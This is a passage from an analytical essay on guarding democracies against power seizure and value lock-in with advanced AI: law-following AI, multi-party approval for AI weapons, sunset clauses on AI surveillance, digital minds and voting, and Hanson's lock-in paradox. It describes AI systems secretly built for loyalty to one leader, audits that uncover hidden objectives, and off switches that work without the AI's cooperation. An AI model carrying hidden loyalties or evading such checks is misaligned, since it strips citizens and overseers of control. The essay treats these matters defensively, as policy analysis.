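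The proposal would require an agency to show that its AI follows the law before using it. Punishing officials afterwards is a weak safeguard, because legal immunity often protects them. The AI would read laws in ordinary language, as a lawyer does, and would give most weight to basic parts of constitutional and criminal law. Which other laws the AI should obey is an open question. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), who support the idea, call it only "plausibly desirable" in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*.

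The main difficulty is that laws can be evil. A reader commenting on the forum post *Law-Following AI 3* points out that law-following AI would have handed Jews to the Nazis and escaped slaves to their owners. People sometimes break laws like these. When the German occupiers tried to round up Denmark's Jews in 1943, Danes smuggled more than 7,000 of them to Sweden, and some Danish police officers helped or looked away.

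Law-following AI is good protection against a leader who has to break the law to stay in power, but it does little against one who controls parliament and can change the law before giving an order. Hitler did much of his early damage under the Enabling Act, so law-following AI would have been little help by the summer of 1933. It also doesn't prevent dangerous acts that are legal. Davidson and colleagues note that secretly building loyalty to one person into an AI system may not break any law, so legislators would have to ban it separately.

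### Dividing control of official AI

A country could also make sure no one person commands enough AI to seize power. Davidson and colleagues describe two ways to do this with autonomous weapons. Different officers could each control a small group of weapons, so a leader planning a coup would need many officers' help. Or a large group of weapons could be designed to act only after several people approve the order, with a court able to veto it.

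The number of approvals matters, and so does who chooses the people giving them. Suppose five officials vote separately on each order. An independent official has a 20% chance of approving an illegal order, while an official handpicked by the leader has a 90% chance. Both kinds of official have a 95% chance of approving a legal order.

| Approvals needed | Illegal order passes with independent officials | Illegal order passes with handpicked officials | Proper order passes |
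|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 6% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 59% | 77% |

Requiring all five officials to approve an order stops nearly every illegal order when the officials are independent, but it also blocks almost a quarter of proper ones, which could be disastrous in a war. Requiring four of five looks like a reasonable compromise. None of the rules works well if the leader picks all five officials. In response to Davidson and colleagues, one reader on the forum LessWrong suggested that leaders might use the fear of coups as an excuse to put their own allies in charge of AI companies.

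Davidson and colleagues also want armies to buy AI from several independent projects, so that one project's secretly loyal systems couldn't overpower the rest. Several weapons makers wouldn't be enough if they all used the same project's AI to design their weapons. Outside auditors would look for hidden loyalties, and would need to see how developers trained the system. In one experiment, the teams that could see a model's training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only talk to the model didn't. As a last resort, people could use an off switch that works without the AI's cooperation.

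These safeguards would help even though a determined president could remove many of them, because some leaders would seize power only if it were easy. Powerful people also have a selfish reason to accept the safeguards, since few can be sure that they will end up in command.

### Protecting the opposition

Voters can remove a government peacefully only if there is somebody to replace it. A government could use AI to weaken the opposition without banning it. Davidson and colleagues point out that governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use. With AI, a tax office that now audits one person in a hundred could audit everyone, or just everyone who gave money to the opposition, and each audit might be legal.

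They propose that governments never use official AI for partisan purposes, and that members of every major party learn what the most powerful systems can do and how officials are using them. The opposition would also have access to AI as good at political strategy as the government's, because otherwise one party could win every election by having far better advice. Forethought adds that people should build communication tools that even a government with advanced AI would struggle to censor.

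Whether these measures work depends on who counts as a major party. A government could fund and brief a compliant opposition while excluding the party most likely to win.

Popper seems too pessimistic about coalitions. He thought a two-party system protects the voters' power best, because parties in a coalition can blame one another, and one that has lost votes can stay in office by finding a new partner. Denmark has many parties and proportional representation, and its voters still replaced the government in 2011, 2015 and 2019.

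### Leaving space unclaimed

The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. A country that captured a millionth of that energy would have a thousand times as much as the whole planet receives from the Sun, and could outgrow everyone else without fighting a war. Almost all the other resources that people could ever use lie beyond the solar system.

Forethought would like countries to agree to wait, for example by promising that nobody will claim most of the Sun's output or most reachable star systems this century. They could also adopt limits that take effect only when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of the Earth's. Another idea, from Ord, is to add a clause to new space laws requiring international agreement before anyone claims resources outside the solar system. Governments might accept such a clause now because they think it will never matter, but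 they may not bother to discuss it for the same reason. A further obstacle is that, since 2015, American law has let citizens own what they mine from asteroids.

Delay works only if other countries notice cheating early, because once a country had a thousandfold advantage, nobody could make it give that up. Rockets are harder to hide than software, so inspectors would have a better chance of catching cheating here than under most agreements on AI.

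### The long reflection

The most ambitious form of delay is to postpone every irreversible choice until people have worked out what they want. Ord thinks humanity should first reach existential security, where the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. It could then begin a "Long Reflection" on which future would be best, and only afterwards try to achieve it. *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists suggested lengths from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's perhaps a million years.

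The loss from waiting could be small compared with what is at stake. A thousand years is a millionth of a billion years, and people could go on changing ordinary laws in the meantime. Finnveden and colleagues think that groups unsure of their values might want stable conditions for this kind of debate, which only the results of the debate could change.

*Reflecting on the Long Reflection* questions whether people can eliminate the great risks without first making some momentous and irreversible decisions. For example, they might set up the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom describes to prevent engineered pandemics, and that might then end free debate.

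Hanson also doubts that expert deliberation has changed people's values much so far. If he is right, a thousand years of deliberation might settle very little, while values kept changing for other reasons.

### A ten-year surveillance law

Suppose terrorists release an engineered virus in a democracy of ten million people, killing 20,000. Parliament passes a law that lets the security service use AI to read every message, track every phone and flag anyone who may be making a weapon. The law expires in ten years unless a majority of parliament's 200 members vote to renew it.

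Ministers who use the surveillance powers will ask parliament to renew them, and the members who vote on renewal will have won their seats in elections held under surveillance. Parliament could leave the decision to a court or a referendum, but the government may choose the judges, and the surveillance service can watch the campaigners.

The members will also know very little about how well the law has worked. The service reports that it has stopped 14 attacks but says the details are secret. There has been no major attack for ten years. If major attacks would happen once every 20 years on average without surveillance, there would still be about a 61% chance of ten years without one, so their absence is weak evidence that the law works. To judge the law, members would need to see the case files, the number of innocent people investigated, and a record of every search involving a politician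 or journalist.

An expiry date on a government power is more useful when the people voting on renewal know how the power is being used. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress passed a law that included a temporary power to demand business records. Congress kept renewing it while the National Security Agency secretly used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden revealed this in 2013, and when the power next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection.

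The surveillance powers could also change the vote. Suppose 110 members want the law to lapse and 90 want to renew it. If 11 opponents change their minds, renewal passes by 101 to 99. A service that has read everyone's messages for ten years probably knows something embarrassing about more than 11 of them. Without blackmailing anyone, it could prosecute a few genuine offences, leak news of an affair, or tell ministers which opponents might accept a job. Some members might vote for renewal just because they feared what the service knew.

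By then the police may depend on the system too. If they have let their detectives go, the country would be less safe without the law than it was before the attack. A member who opposed the original law could sensibly vote to keep it.

Parliament could write a better law. It could:

- set a two-year term, which gives the service less time to gather secrets
- require 120 votes for renewal, so that 30 opponents would have to change sides instead of 11
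- let the opposition choose inspectors who can read every search record
- require a court's permission for each search of a politician, judge or journalist
- keep enough detectives to manage without the system
- give a court the means to switch the AI off on the expiry date

The government could still declare a new emergency the next day, and the service might corrupt the inspectors. Even so, a two-year grant on these terms would be defensible after a real attack. Whether a ten-year grant ended would depend mostly on whether the people holding the power wanted to give it back.

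### Is the procedure itself locked in?

Locking in today's voting systems would be a pity because they are not very good. In many elections, voters can choose only one candidate and have no way to show what they think of the others. Forethought notes that researchers have long known of better methods, such as letting people approve as many candidates as they like, but institutions rarely adopt them because new voting rules change who has power.

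A country could instead let people change the voting rules slowly. To amend Denmark's constitution, parliament must pass the change, then pass it again after an election. Voters must then approve it in a referendum, by a majority that includes at least 40% of everyone eligible to vote. AI could enforce this process while leaving people free to improve everything, including the process itself. Danish democracy could then end only after several bad elections in a row.

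Popper would close even that route, by forbidding any change that stops people from removing their rulers. This is a deliberate lock-in, but it is the easiest one to defend because it protects the means of correcting other mistakes. Somebody still has to decide which changes it forbids. Extending a parliament's term from four years to five probably wouldn't count, and extending it to forty would, but there is no obvious line between them. Judges whom elected governments gradually replace could move the line as they learned more, while an AI that kept its original understanding would leave the line where it first drew it.

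### Who counts as a voter?

Voters can be slow to share power with people who have none. In 1959, Swiss men voted against letting women vote in national elections, and they only approved it in 1971. In the canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden, men refused women a vote in cantonal affairs as late as 1990, before Switzerland's highest court overruled them.

Digital minds make the problem much harder. Forethought expects almost all future beings to be digital, because they can copy themselves quickly. If each had the right to vote, they would soon control every election, and humans could never outvote them to take that right away. If none had it, people might own billions of beings who had no lawful way to object.

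Temporary rules seem best for digital minds, since nobody yet knows which of them would have interests of their own. Withholding the vote for ten years is easier to undo than granting it, but if those minds can suffer, the delay could be terrible for them. They would need protection that doesn't depend on voting, such as a court that hears cases brought on their behalf.

Moral reflection has the same weakness as voting, because somebody has to choose who takes part and when the discussion is over.

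### Can a power that prevents lock-in cause it?

MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox" in which people must first lock in some institutions to prevent a thorough lock-in of values. Hanson objects in Overcoming Bias that a central power able to hold a long reflection, or to limit competition between nations, could easily lock in values itself. He expects this to happen much faster than it would through competition. He also suspects that many people like the idea of such a power because they think they already know the best values and fear those values would lose.

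How serious this is depends on how long the central power lasts. Suppose unregulated competition has a 20% chance of locking in bad values. A central power cuts that to 5%, but each year there is a 0.2% chance that somebody captures it and imposes bad values. Over 25 years, the total risk is about 10%, so the central power is worth having. Over 100 years, it is about 22%, so the world would be safer without it. Over 10,000 years, capture is almost certain. These figures are invented, but any fixed yearly risk of capture gives the same pattern.

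Hanson's objection is therefore very strong against a world government that supervises a long reflection for thousands of years. It is much weaker against expiry dates, law-following AI and divided control, which a country can adopt without creating a new central power. Several states could also agree by treaty to postpone irreversible choices. Nobody could capture all of these states at once, although any of them might break the agreement.

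The first group to build AGI might become a central power whether or not anyone planned it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, thinks such a group may have to stop others from destroying the world with AGI, because no competent international body exists to do it. But he argues that the group should then hand the future to a process that lets people grow morally, rather than impose its own values or those of any company, nation or even present-day humanity. He also rejects an immediate vote of all humanity to settle everything.

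Soares is right about what the group should aim for, but he gives only weak reasons to expect that it will. He thinks that people wise enough to solve alignment would probably see the need for restraint, and that the researchers he knows already do. But those researchers may not be in charge when alignment is solved. A government could take over the project, as Leicht expects, and its leaders might have no doubts about their values. Even a modest group would have to choose the process, and its own values would influence that choice.

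A government could make its intentions easier to believe by setting a date for giving up control and letting several other governments hold keys that its AI would need to keep working after that date. It would have to do this before it became too strong for anyone to hold it to the promise.
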